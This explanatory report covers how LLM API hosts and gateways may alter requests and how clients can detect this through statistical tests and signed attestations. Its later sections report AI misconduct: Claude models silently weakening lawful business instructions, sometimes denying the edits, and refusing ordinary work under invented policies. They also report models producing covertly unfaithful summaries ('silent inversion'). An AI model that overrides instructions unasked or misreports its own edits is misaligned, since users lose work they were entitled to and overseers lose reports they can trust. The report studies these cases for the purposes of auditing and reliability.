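Answers to questions with no right answer can shift much further. Tosea.ai, which makes presentation software and offers a tool for checking APIs, tested this in *We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT*. The test put the system prompts of two coding agents before questions that call for a one-word answer, and asked each question 40 times. With Claude Code's prompt, GPT-5.5 named blue as its random colour all 40 times. Meaningless filler also changed its answers. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, GPT-5.5 said 47 in 39 of 40 tries without filler, but 42 in 24 of 40 tries with 3,240 tokens of filler. The same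 filler barely affected GPT-4o mini. Forty answers is a small sample, but the change in GPT-5.5's answers is too large to be explained by chance.

### Separators and answer formats

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changes to a prompt's spacing, separators and capital letters could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, even though the prompt's meaning stayed the same. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites this result as evidence that format affects a model's performance.

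Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, found that the character separating examples in a prompt had a large effect on newer models' scores. They put a few solved examples before each question in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and tried 30 different separators, changing nothing else. Scores with the best and worst separators differed by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". A larger Llama model was no more robust than the small one.

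These gaps compare the best of 30 characters with the worst, whereas a host makes one change. GPT-4o's average was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark accounts for more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation falls to about six points, which is still large for a character few people would notice. A gateway could cause this kind of change by stripping line breaks to save tokens. Su and colleagues focused on open models partly because closed ones such as OpenAI's involve undisclosed processing, which could have confounded the results.

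Asking for a different answer format can also change a model's score. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) sent four open models 200 questions from each of seven tests and asked for the answers in five formats, including plain text and JSON. With five repeats, this produced 140,000 answers. The gap between the best and worst formats averaged 76 points for Phi-4, 55 for Gemma 2 9B, 22 for Mistral 7B and 2 for Qwen2.5 72B.

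Phi-4 could probably have answered many of the questions it was marked wrong on. When Mehta asked for JSON, the model usually wrapped its answer in a code block, and the scoring program could read fewer than 3% of its answers. Mehta also limited answers to 24 tokens, which left almost no room for the format that asks for reasoning first. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues, who similarly argue that rigid answer extraction can exaggerate a model's sensitivity.

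This is still a failure for software, because a program written to parse bare JSON may reject an answer that a person could easily read.

### Earlier turns left out

Leaving out most of a conversation can do little harm to a model's answers. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the later user messages in 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges. Each model answered once with the full history and again with shortened versions of it, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

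Keeping only the previous exchange gave comparable quality for three of the four models, as did replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. Keeping the user's messages but removing all the replies gave comparable quality for only one model, and deleting everything before the current message made all four clearly worse. The researchers counted quality as comparable even when the shortened version lost by a modest margin.

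Short histories are often enough because 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own. A model's earlier replies can also cause errors in its later ones. In one example, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked for code that used another. With its earlier reply in the context, the model copied over a setting that didn't belong in the new code. Huang and colleagues found this kind of problem in 14% of 729 GPT-5.2 responses.

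These problems differ from a model's general difficulty with long texts. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 errors in the three most common categories disappeared, which suggests that the content of the replies caused them, not their length. Asking again can remove some errors by itself. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) controls for this on a subset of conversations with Qwen3-14B, where editing an earlier reply helped more than rerunning the conversation. The effects of editing varied by task and model.

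*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) reports a similar benefit for six models that answer questions about videos. The experimenters deleted the models' earlier replies, kept the user's messages and had the models answer again. Accuracy on 3,218 questions rose for every model, by 2.4 to 12.1 points.

Dropping the oldest turns is riskier because it deletes the user's messages as well. Some of the conversations Huang and colleagues studied begin with a long passage, followed by questions about it. If the host drops the first message, the model has to answer the questions without the passage. The wheelchair message in the railway's chat is a similar case.

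The model also had more information than it might after a silent cut. When the researchers removed the replies, they left placeholders and told the model what the placeholders meant, but a gateway may leave no trace of what it removes. The conversations had only five to ten exchanges, so they provide little evidence about coding agents, which may need a decision from hundreds of steps earlier.

### Temperature and top-p

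Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 usually has little effect on accuracy. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions, using gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and two recent Qwen models. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 points. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), GPT-5.4 looked for faults in written requirements at five temperatures from 0 to 1, and its median accuracy stayed between 64% and 66%.

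Wang and colleagues at Stanford also varied temperature and top-p for four commercial models on two benchmarks and found no significant change in accuracy. Another possible explanation for a null result from a hosted API is that the host never applied the setting.

Other tests have found larger differences. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that accuracy varied by up to 15% with temperature and up to 8% with top-p, across nine models and three datasets.

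Some models score much lower at temperatures above 1. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested 13 small open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, six models lost between 17 and 38 points from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost points because they rambled until they reached the output limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers.

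Long answers are affected most, probably because a model has to continue from any bad token it picks. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of ruining the answer, an answer of 212 tokens, the median on La Rosa's easier mathematics test, would avoid this 81% of the time. An answer of 398 tokens, the median on MMLU-Pro, would avoid it only 67% of the time.

Top-p prevents much of this by removing the unlikely tokens. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, neither top-p nor three similar settings improved accuracy for the models that were already stable. At 1.3, all four helped the fragile models, and the best one brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at 0.7. A gateway that drops a client's top-p may therefore have no visible effect at one temperature but greatly reduce accuracy at another. La Rosa used only 50 questions per test, and the 50 from MMLU-Pro were all about business,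 so the exact losses are uncertain.

### Which changes are likely to matter

| Change to the request | Study | Models and sample | Effect | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's identity in the system prompt | Neumann and colleagues | 6 models, 50 groups, 40 ranking scenarios | Sentiment range up by as much as 0.34 | Style, bias, some rankings |
| Instruction to refuse | Gupta and Tanwisuth | 13 models, 28 to 850 requests each | $c$ of 0.30, against 0.55 with instructions to answer | Refusals |
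| Safety wording for agents | *Guardrails as Scapegoats* | 4 models, 15 invented-policy refusals | More such refusals in all four | Refusals |
| Chat app's system prompt | Wang and colleagues, Stanford | 5 models, 9 benchmarks | Agreement between runs down 1.9 points | Consistency |
| Coding agent's system prompt (vendor's test) | *We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT* | 2 models, 40 answers per question | One colour in 40 of 40 answers from GPT-5.5 | Word choice |
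| Character between examples | Su and colleagues | 3 small open models and GPT-4o, 30 characters | 18 to 46 points from best to worst | Accuracy |
| Answer format | Mehta | 4 models, 140,000 answers | 2 to 76 points from best to worst | Readability to software, and so accuracy |
| Only the last exchange kept | Huang and colleagues | 4 models, 350 conversations | Comparable quality for 3 of 4 | Little on average |
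| All history deleted | Huang and colleagues | Same | Worse for all 4 | Quality, relevance |
| Model's own replies deleted | *The Cost of Conversation* | 6 video models, 3,218 questions | Up 2.4 to 12.1 points | Accuracy |
| Temperature 0 or 1 | *Blind Men and the Elephant* | 4 models, 1,094 questions | At most 0.46 points | Almost nothing |
| Temperature from 0 to 1 | *Two Truths and A Lie?* | GPT-5.4, one set of requirements | Median accuracy 64% to 66% | Little on average |
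| Temperature or top-p | *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* | 9 models, 3 datasets | Up to 15% and 8% | Accuracy |
| Temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 | La Rosa | 13 small models, 50 questions per test | 6 models lose 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro | Accuracy, through broken output |

The largest numbers come from the two format studies, which measure the gap between extremes, mostly in small or old models. For a developer who uses a strong current model and reads its answers directly, a changed separator is less of a risk than the table suggests. The risk is greater when software parses the answers, because one code block can turn a correct answer into an error.

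Added safety text matters to anyone who measures refusals. The shift is moderate, but it was in the same direction in every model that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, so collecting more data won't average it out. None of these studies measured tool choice, but in the AgentProv experiments, ordinary system messages rarely changed it.

The harm from dropped context depends almost entirely on what the host drops. The model may even do better without its own earlier replies, but it can be unable to answer correctly without a document or a requirement that the user stated once.

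Modest changes to temperature or top-p within the usual range mostly affect wording, so different phrasing from two hosts doesn't show that either gives worse answers. Losing the reasoning effort setting is more worrying, as gpt-oss-120b's mathematics scores showed.

### When the average hides the change

The average score on a test can stay the same even when the answers to individual prompts change. In the railway example, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 makes the most likely of the three words less likely and the other two more likely. A test could have three questions, each answered by choosing among three words with those same probabilities. If the right answer is the most likely word in one question, the second most likely in another and the least likely in the third, the expected score is 33.3% at both temperatures, because the probabilities always add up to 100%. But raising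 the temperature lowers the chance of a correct answer by 10.6 percentage points on one question and raises it by 6.0 and 4.6 points on the others.

A real test contains more questions that the model usually gets right, so the changes won't cancel exactly. But a company may depend on a single prompt that it sends a million times, and the benchmark average is a poor guide to how the model performs on that prompt.

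Single runs can differ widely even when nobody changes anything. In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, GPT-5.4 missed from 50% to 80% of real faults in different runs at a temperature of zero, while the median accuracy hardly changed with temperature. Someone who compared one run before a change with one run after it could easily see an improvement or a decline that the change didn't cause.

Measuring the effect on one prompt takes many more samples than most developers collect. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) studies questions individually, typically drawing 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. If a model gets a question right half the time, 1,500 answers give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. With five answers, the standard error is 22 points, which would hide even a fall from 50% to 30%.

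## Why clients cannot easily detect a changed request

The simplest check for a changed request, sending the same request again later and comparing the answers, is unreliable because the answers can differ even when nothing has been changed. At ordinary temperatures, the model picks its words partly at random. At temperature zero, the answers should match exactly, but on hosted models they often don't.

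### Different answers at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time.

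All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A small difference like this can change the rest of an answer.

Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits of every number and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A model performs a huge number of such sums, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, the order of addition can decide which one scores higher.

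A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the railway's help desk could get a different answer at rush hour than at midnight, with the same request, model and settings. Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel parts finish, which people often blame, is not the main cause of these differences, because a server that processes exactly the same batch twice gets exactly the same results.

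The lab rewrote the relevant operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang that builds on this work, but a customer of a hosted API benefits only if the host turns such a mode on.

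According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers, especially for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several hosts at temperature zero, and the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

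A client therefore has to collect many answers and test whether the two sets come from the same distribution.

### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare an API's answers with answers from a reference endpoint that received the same prompts and settings. Their method first needs a measure of how similar two answers are. They count the positions at which both have the same token:

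$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

A Hamming kernel measures how similar two texts are by checking whether their tokens match at each position. It is crude but quick to compute. If each word is one token, "The last train leaves at 22:15" and "The last train departs at 22:15" match at five of six positions. Inserting "direct" before "train" in the first sentence leaves only the first two positions matching, because every later word moves along by one.

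The test then compares the similarity of answers within each set with the similarity between the sets. For reference answers $p$ and API answers $q$, the maximum mean discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Suppose two reference answers to the same prompt match at 20 positions on average, two API answers also match at 20, but a reference answer and an API answer match at only 15. The discrepancy is 20 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 10. It would be close to zero if both sets of answers came from the same distribution. The client estimates how large the discrepancy can get by chance by repeatedly drawing pairs of samples from the reference endpoint and recomputing it, or by shuffling the labels as in the AgentProv test.

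Gao and colleagues tried this on open models that they had altered with several kinds of quantisation or with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. They asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens to 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages. With an average of ten answers per passage and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It was much weaker at detecting a copy with 16-bit numbers, which differs very little from the original.

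"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar each. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed from those of the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, one or two such results would be expected if all 31 endpoints were faithful. Some endpoints' outputs were further from the reference than those of a completely different model would have been. Model substitution could explain this, but so could a badly applied sampling setting or an added prompt, since either can change answers a lot.

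### Ranking one answer per prompt

The rank-based uniformity test (RUT) needs only one API answer per prompt. It does most of its sampling on a local copy of the model, which doesn't add to the API bill (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*).

For each prompt, the client gets one answer from the API and generates, say, 50 more with a local copy of the model. It then scores all 51 with the local copy. At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks the possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer made only of top-ranked tokens scores zero, since the logarithm of 1 is 0, and less likely tokens raise the score.

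The client next calculates the rank of the API's answer, which is the share of local answers that score lower. If 30 of the 50 do, the rank is 0.6. When the API and the local copy run the same model with the same prompt and settings, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the host has raised the temperature, the API's answers contain more unusual words and the ranks cluster near 1. A lower temperature pushes the ranks towards 0.

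The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how unevenly the ranks from $n$ prompts are spread:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest rank. Four prompts with ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of 0.02, which is ordinary. Ranks of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.78, well above the 5% threshold of roughly 0.45. A real audit would use far more than four prompts.

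Zhu and colleagues tested RUT on quantised copies, fine-tuned copies, different models and models with a hidden system prompt that weakened their safety training. RUT detected more of these changes than model equality testing with the same number of API calls. It also works with ordinary user questions, which a host would struggle to recognise as a test. But the client needs the model's weights and a machine that can run them. Zhu and colleagues also report that small mismatches in decoding affect RUT less than they affect methods that compare strings, which makes RUT less useful for checking whether a host applied the client's settings.

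### Comparing style over time

A client without a local copy can compare an API's new answers with its old ones. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, do this with features of the writing, such as its vocabulary range, its emotional tone and how analytical it sounds. For each feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

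$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

If 40% of January's texts score below some level of positivity and 55% of February's do, $D$ is at least 0.15. Whether that is statistically significant depends on the number of texts. With 100 from each month, $D$ has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 5% level, but with 2,000 it only has to exceed 0.043. Dima and colleagues generated 2,000 fictional reviews with each OpenAI model, as well as 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets.

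Testing many features increases the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so a client with seven features would require a p-value below 0.7% instead of 5%. Another remedy, Fisher's method, combines the p-values into one, but it assumes that the features are independent, which is doubtful for two measures of emotional tone.

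The method could distinguish between language models, but the five OpenAI models in the study differed widely in capability, from the small text-ada-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A sentence added to the prompt would usually be harder to detect. Dima and colleagues also explored injected instructions that shift the overall sentiment of a model's answers while each answer still looks normal. If a host silently told a model to sound cheerful, the effect would be the same, and someone reading the answers one at a time would probably miss it.

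### One token every hour

The cheapest method uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x", ask for a single token in reply and record the log probabilities of the top candidates. These vary a little from request to request because of the rounding described above, so the client repeats the request and takes averages. The test statistic is the average gap between two periods, or between two endpoints:

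$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average log probability of token $i$, and $n$ is the number of different tokens observed. Shuffling the samples between the two groups shows how large $S$ can get by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models, including versions with only one step of extra training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.915 at telling altered models from originals, while model equality testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with their method, $146 with model equality testing and $332 with a set of algebra questions.

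One study monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint, so the study used a much stricter threshold of 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's usual variation.

The main limitation is that log probabilities are often unavailable. Only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded (23%) returned them when requested. Anthropic's API didn't offer them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues.

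| Method | Access needed | API cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, and a reference endpoint or earlier answers | About 250 answers, under $1 | 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Text, and a local copy of the model | One answer per prompt | Detected more than model equality testing with the same number of calls |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on style | Text, and earlier answers | Thousands of texts | Distinguished older OpenAI models |
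| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities, and earlier samples | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints |

### Where the tests fail

Cai and colleagues tested several methods for detecting a provider that secretly replaces a model and wants to avoid being caught. The text classifiers they trained to tell original models from 8-bit copies were right about half the time, no better than chance. Benchmarks were little better, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy scoring 77.8%.

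Model equality testing detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher rate of 77.4%, but that figure is a median that also covers watermarks and coarser quantisation. The test detected 8-bit copies of larger models more often, but a provider could defeat it by using the copy for only some of the answers. When the copy produced only 20% of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate.

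The test can also produce a false positive for an honest host. Cai and colleagues note that the discrepancy can be quite large even for a reputable provider such as Together, because hosts run the same model with different software. Log probabilities were the most informative signal, but they too varied between chips and software versions.

A provider can make changes harder to detect by withholding information. If it doesn't disclose the temperature, an auditor can't tell whether a low benchmark score comes from a high temperature or a weaker model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a determined provider, and see more promise in hardware attestation, which uses the chip itself to verify what ran.

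Most of the known changes to requests didn't come from a provider trying to evade a test. Azure's servers ignored the reasoning effort setting in every request, including those containing Artificial Analysis' exam questions. Tests are much more useful for detecting that kind of fault than Cai and colleagues' results suggest.

### Knowing that something changed, but not what

All four tests check whether two sets of outputs differ, but none identifies the cause. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to identify it, because they argue that any systematic change can affect a client and that the provider should disclose it. That is reasonable for detecting changes, but a developer who wants to fix a product also needs to know the cause.

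Suppose the railway's help desk starts giving shorter and less careful answers. The host may have added an instruction to be brief, lowered the reasoning effort, reduced the output limit or switched to a smaller model. A gateway may have dropped the part of the conversation that called for detail. Any of these changes could produce a significant result on the same test, and the answers might look much the same.

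Running several checks can narrow the possibilities, because they have different blind spots. The table gives the likely outcome for five kinds of change.

| Change | Comparing full answers | Log probabilities for "x" | Input token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence added to every prompt | Likely to detect it | Likely to detect it | Rises, if the host counts the sentence |
| Different temperature | Detects a large change | Misses it if the host reports probabilities before applying the temperature | No change |
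| Old messages dropped | Only with long test conversations | Misses it | Falls, if the host counts after dropping them |
| Lower reasoning effort | Likely, on hard questions | Depends on how the model receives the setting | Little or no change |
| Quantised model | Sometimes | Likely to detect it | No change |

Fingerprints that are mostly unaffected by the prompt, such as those from LLMmap and AgentProv, can also help. If the fingerprint still matches but the wording of the answers has changed, a changed prompt or setting is a more likely cause than a new model.

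The most direct test is to vary one setting and see whether the answers change. A client that suspects a host of ignoring temperature can ask the same open question 50 times at 0 and 50 times at 1. If the answers are equally varied, the host probably isn't applying the value. Smaller changes take more answers to detect. In the railway example, the most likely first word has a probability of 77.1% at a temperature of 0.7 and 66.5% at 1.0. A client that knows the 77.1% figure exactly, from a local copy of the model, needs about 130 answers for an 80% chance of noticing that the probability has dropped to 66.5%.

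### Closed models on their makers' own APIs

A client that uses GPT-6.2 or Claude through the maker's own API has no reference endpoint, so it can only compare the API with itself at an earlier date. This can reveal a new change, but if the maker was already adding a hidden sentence when the client took its first sample, every later sample will match. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they watched. This is good evidence that the endpoints were stable, but not that OpenAI adds no text to prompts, because text that stays the same causes no change.

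Some closed models are also available through a cloud platform, so a client can compare the two routes. If the results differ, the client knows that the routes handle the request differently, but not which one passes it on intact.

The client also relies on the provider for most of the evidence. OpenAI's token count left out the sentence the company had added for GPT-4o mini, and log probabilities come from the same server as the answer. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could recognise the prompt "x" they send every hour and return consistent values only for that prompt. They think this would be risky, since the provider would look much worse if someone found out.

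A provider can also block a test unintentionally. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when Chauvin and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter. OpenAI's own API still accepted requests for one token. The change may have had an ordinary technical reason, but it ended one-token monitoring of these models through OpenRouter.

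### The arithmetic of rare changes

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If a provider altered that share of requests at random, the chance that $n$ test requests include at least one altered request would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0003)^n$$

For a 95% chance, $n$ has to be about 10,000. A typical audit with model equality testing uses 250 answers from the API and would have a 7% chance of including one.

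Sending a test request that gets altered is also much easier than noticing the alteration. Suppose 0.03% of requests are altered, and the model normally answers 90% of the test questions correctly but gets every altered one wrong. The average score would then fall by only 0.027 percentage points. By the formula used earlier for a three-point drop in Claude Code, detecting this would take about 19 million requests before the change and as many afterwards, which is too many for a client to run in practice.

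These figures assume that each request has the same independent chance of being altered, which is often false. Anthropic's routing error in 2025 tended to keep a conversation on the same wrong server, so one client could have encountered the fault repeatedly while another sent thousands of requests without encountering it.

The assumption fails completely when the change depends on the topic, as it did with Fable's safeguards. A tester who sent ten million passages from Wikipedia might never have triggered them, however good the statistical test. If the safeguards had altered 30% of questions about distributed training, someone who knew to test that topic would have had a 96% chance of getting at least one question altered in nine tries. But they would still have needed to recognise a weakened answer without an unrestricted copy of Fable to compare it with.

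Public disclosure therefore helps clients a lot, even if it doesn't identify individual requests, because it can narrow their search from all possible topics to one.

### When the model itself departs from the request

A model can receive every word of a request and still ignore or soften an instruction, so a client cannot conclude from such an answer alone that someone changed the request. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) measured how often models do this when given clear, lawful instructions for business tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, writing a personnel policy or updating an internal API. AlShikh counted a silent override when a model weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change.

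Fifteen models each received 145 prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode the instructions in 42.8% of them and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, and the highest rates among them were 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The gap was widest in these areas:

| Business area | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Human resources | 66.7% | 5.1% |
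| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Financial and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |

The 2,175 evaluations cover each model and prompt only once, so the figure for a single area could change in a repeat test. The overall gap between the two Claude models and the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

For a developer who uses Claude to draft contracts, the model is therefore a more likely cause than a gateway when a clause comes back softer than requested. But AlShikh ran the tests through live APIs, where a provider's hidden instruction to be cautious could produce the same result. When Claude was challenged over 65 of the overrides, 75.4% of its replies admitted that it had substituted its own judgement, and another 20% deflected, denied the edit or kept the caveats. The admissions fit AlShikh's explanation, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as the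 agents that blamed invented policies showed.

Other research makes it more plausible that the model itself plays a role. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that don't follow instructions to summarise a document when they classify it as objectionable. In one example, the model's reasoning labels the document as fabricated propaganda, and its summary is then completely unfaithful to the text. In the most hidden form, which the paper calls "silent inversion", the output contains no sign that the model departed from the task. GPT-4o did this even with a system prompt meant to prevent it. The paper attributes the behaviour to alignment training, the stage that teaches a model which answers people prefer.

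Models also break instructions for more ordinary reasons. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the result and the final response but violated an instruction. The models most often broke instructions about the answer's content and format, when to ask for clarification, and procedures such as avoiding redundant tool calls. A client who noticed one of these violations could easily suspect that the host had rewritten the system prompt.

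With an open-weight model, the client can find out whether the host is responsible by running the same request several times on a local copy. If the local copy ignores the instruction as often as the API does, the client does not need a change by the host to explain it. With a closed model, the client can check whether the same thing happens when the request is sent through different routes. If it does, the gateway is probably not the cause, but hidden text added by the model's maker could still be.

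### What a client can do

A client can start by setting every value itself, including temperature, top-p, reasoning effort, output limit and what happens when a conversation is too long. It should ask for a dated version of the model if the provider offers one, and on a gateway it should name a single host and turn off automatic switching. A host can still ignore these values, but the client no longer has to wonder whether a default has changed.

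The client should also save each request exactly as sent, along with the full response, including the token counts, finish reason and host name, because logs can reveal changes that nobody was looking for. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) used Codex for its study and recorded a hash, a short code that changes if the data does, of the program's entry for the model. On 24 October 2026 the entry alternated between two versions within minutes, and neither matched the recorded hash. Without the hash, this would probably have gone unnoticed. The versions differed in their base instructions and in the context window, which was 500,000 tokens in one and 272,000 in the other. The study didn't test whether this affected the answers, and most of the differences concerned features that it had turned off.

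Canary prompts are a fixed set of test requests that a client sends on a schedule. They are most useful if the client starts before anything seems wrong, so that it has normal answers to compare with later ones. The railway might include a one-word question to check temperature, a question about a hard journey to check reasoning effort, and a long conversation with an important fact in the first message to check for dropped history. It should also include questions like those its passengers ask, because a change that depends on the topic won't affect a generic test. Each prompt needs several repeats, and the alarm threshold has to be strict enough to prevent frequent false alarms, which staff would learn to ignore.

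If monitoring flags a possible change, the client can send the same prompts through the gateway and directly to the model's maker, alternating between the two so that time of day and load are similar for both. For an open-weight model, the client can instead compare the gateway with its own copy, run on a suitable server rented for a few hours. If a difference appears on only one route, the client can report that specific difference.

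A provider may not explain a change when asked about it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some of the changes they had detected, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A client can then move to another host, or stay and keep running the canaries.

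## A proposal for signed records of requests and outputs

With canary prompts, a client can learn that a host has probably changed something, but not which requests it changed. A signed record attached to every response could let the client identify those requests. Guan proposed such a record, called AEX, in March 2026, prompted by the audit of shadow APIs. AEX adds an attestation, a signed statement that binds a request to the output returned for it, to the responses of ordinary model APIs. The rest of the response stays the same, so existing programs should keep working.

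Ordinary web encryption doesn't stop a gateway from changing requests or responses, because the client's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the client can't tell from the outside whether the gateway returned the provider's exact response or a substitute. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that a request may also pass through several gateways, while the client usually configures only the first and can't see the others. It reports on a study in which nine of 428 gateways inserted malicious code into a model's tool calls.

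### How AEX identifies a request

Guan combines three standard tools. A hash is a short code that changes whenever the text does. Canonical JSON is a fixed way of writing structured data, so two computers get the same hash even if one adds spaces or reorders the fields. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

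The client turns AEX on by adding an `attestation` field to its request. The server hashes the request it received and the answer it returns, signs both hashes and puts them in the response. The client then hashes the request it sent and compares the results. The hash of the request, which Guan calls the request commitment, is

$$c = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{AEX-REQ-V1} \,\|\, \text{JCS}(\text{BoundRequestInput}(R, B, N))\big)$$

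SHA-256 is the hash function, JCS is canonical JSON, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. The label AEX-REQ-V1 prevents anyone from passing off another kind of hash as a request hash. $R$ is the request without its attestation field, $B$ states which fields the hash covers, and $N$ is an optional random number chosen by the client. Without $N$, someone who saw the hash of a short, predictable request could work out the request by hashing likely candidates.

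Some gateways add harmless fields, such as a tracking number, so the client sets $B$ to one of three modes to choose which fields the hash covers. Full mode covers the whole request, exclude mode covers everything except the fields the client lists, and include mode covers only the fields it lists. The hash also covers $B$, so a gateway can't switch the client to a weaker mode without detection.

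Include mode needs an extra safeguard against added settings. The railway's request doesn't contain a top-p value. If the railway lists top-p anyway, AEX records top-p in a list of absent fields, which is also part of the hash. If a gateway then inserts a top-p of 0.5, the hash changes.

### A gateway that makes two changes

Suppose a gateway receives the railway's request for the last train to York, adds the system message "Recommend first-class tickets where possible", and lowers the output limit from 200 tokens to 50. The mode determines whether the hash changes.

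| Fields the hash covers | Added system message | Lower output limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | Changes the hash | Changes the hash |
| All except a tracking number | Changes the hash | Changes the hash |
| Only the model and messages | Changes the hash | No effect |
| Only the model, messages, output limit, temperature and top-p | Changes the hash | Changes the hash |

A client that lists only the model and messages could therefore get a result showing no changes even though the gateway cuts its answers short. Full mode is the safest choice unless it causes false alarms.

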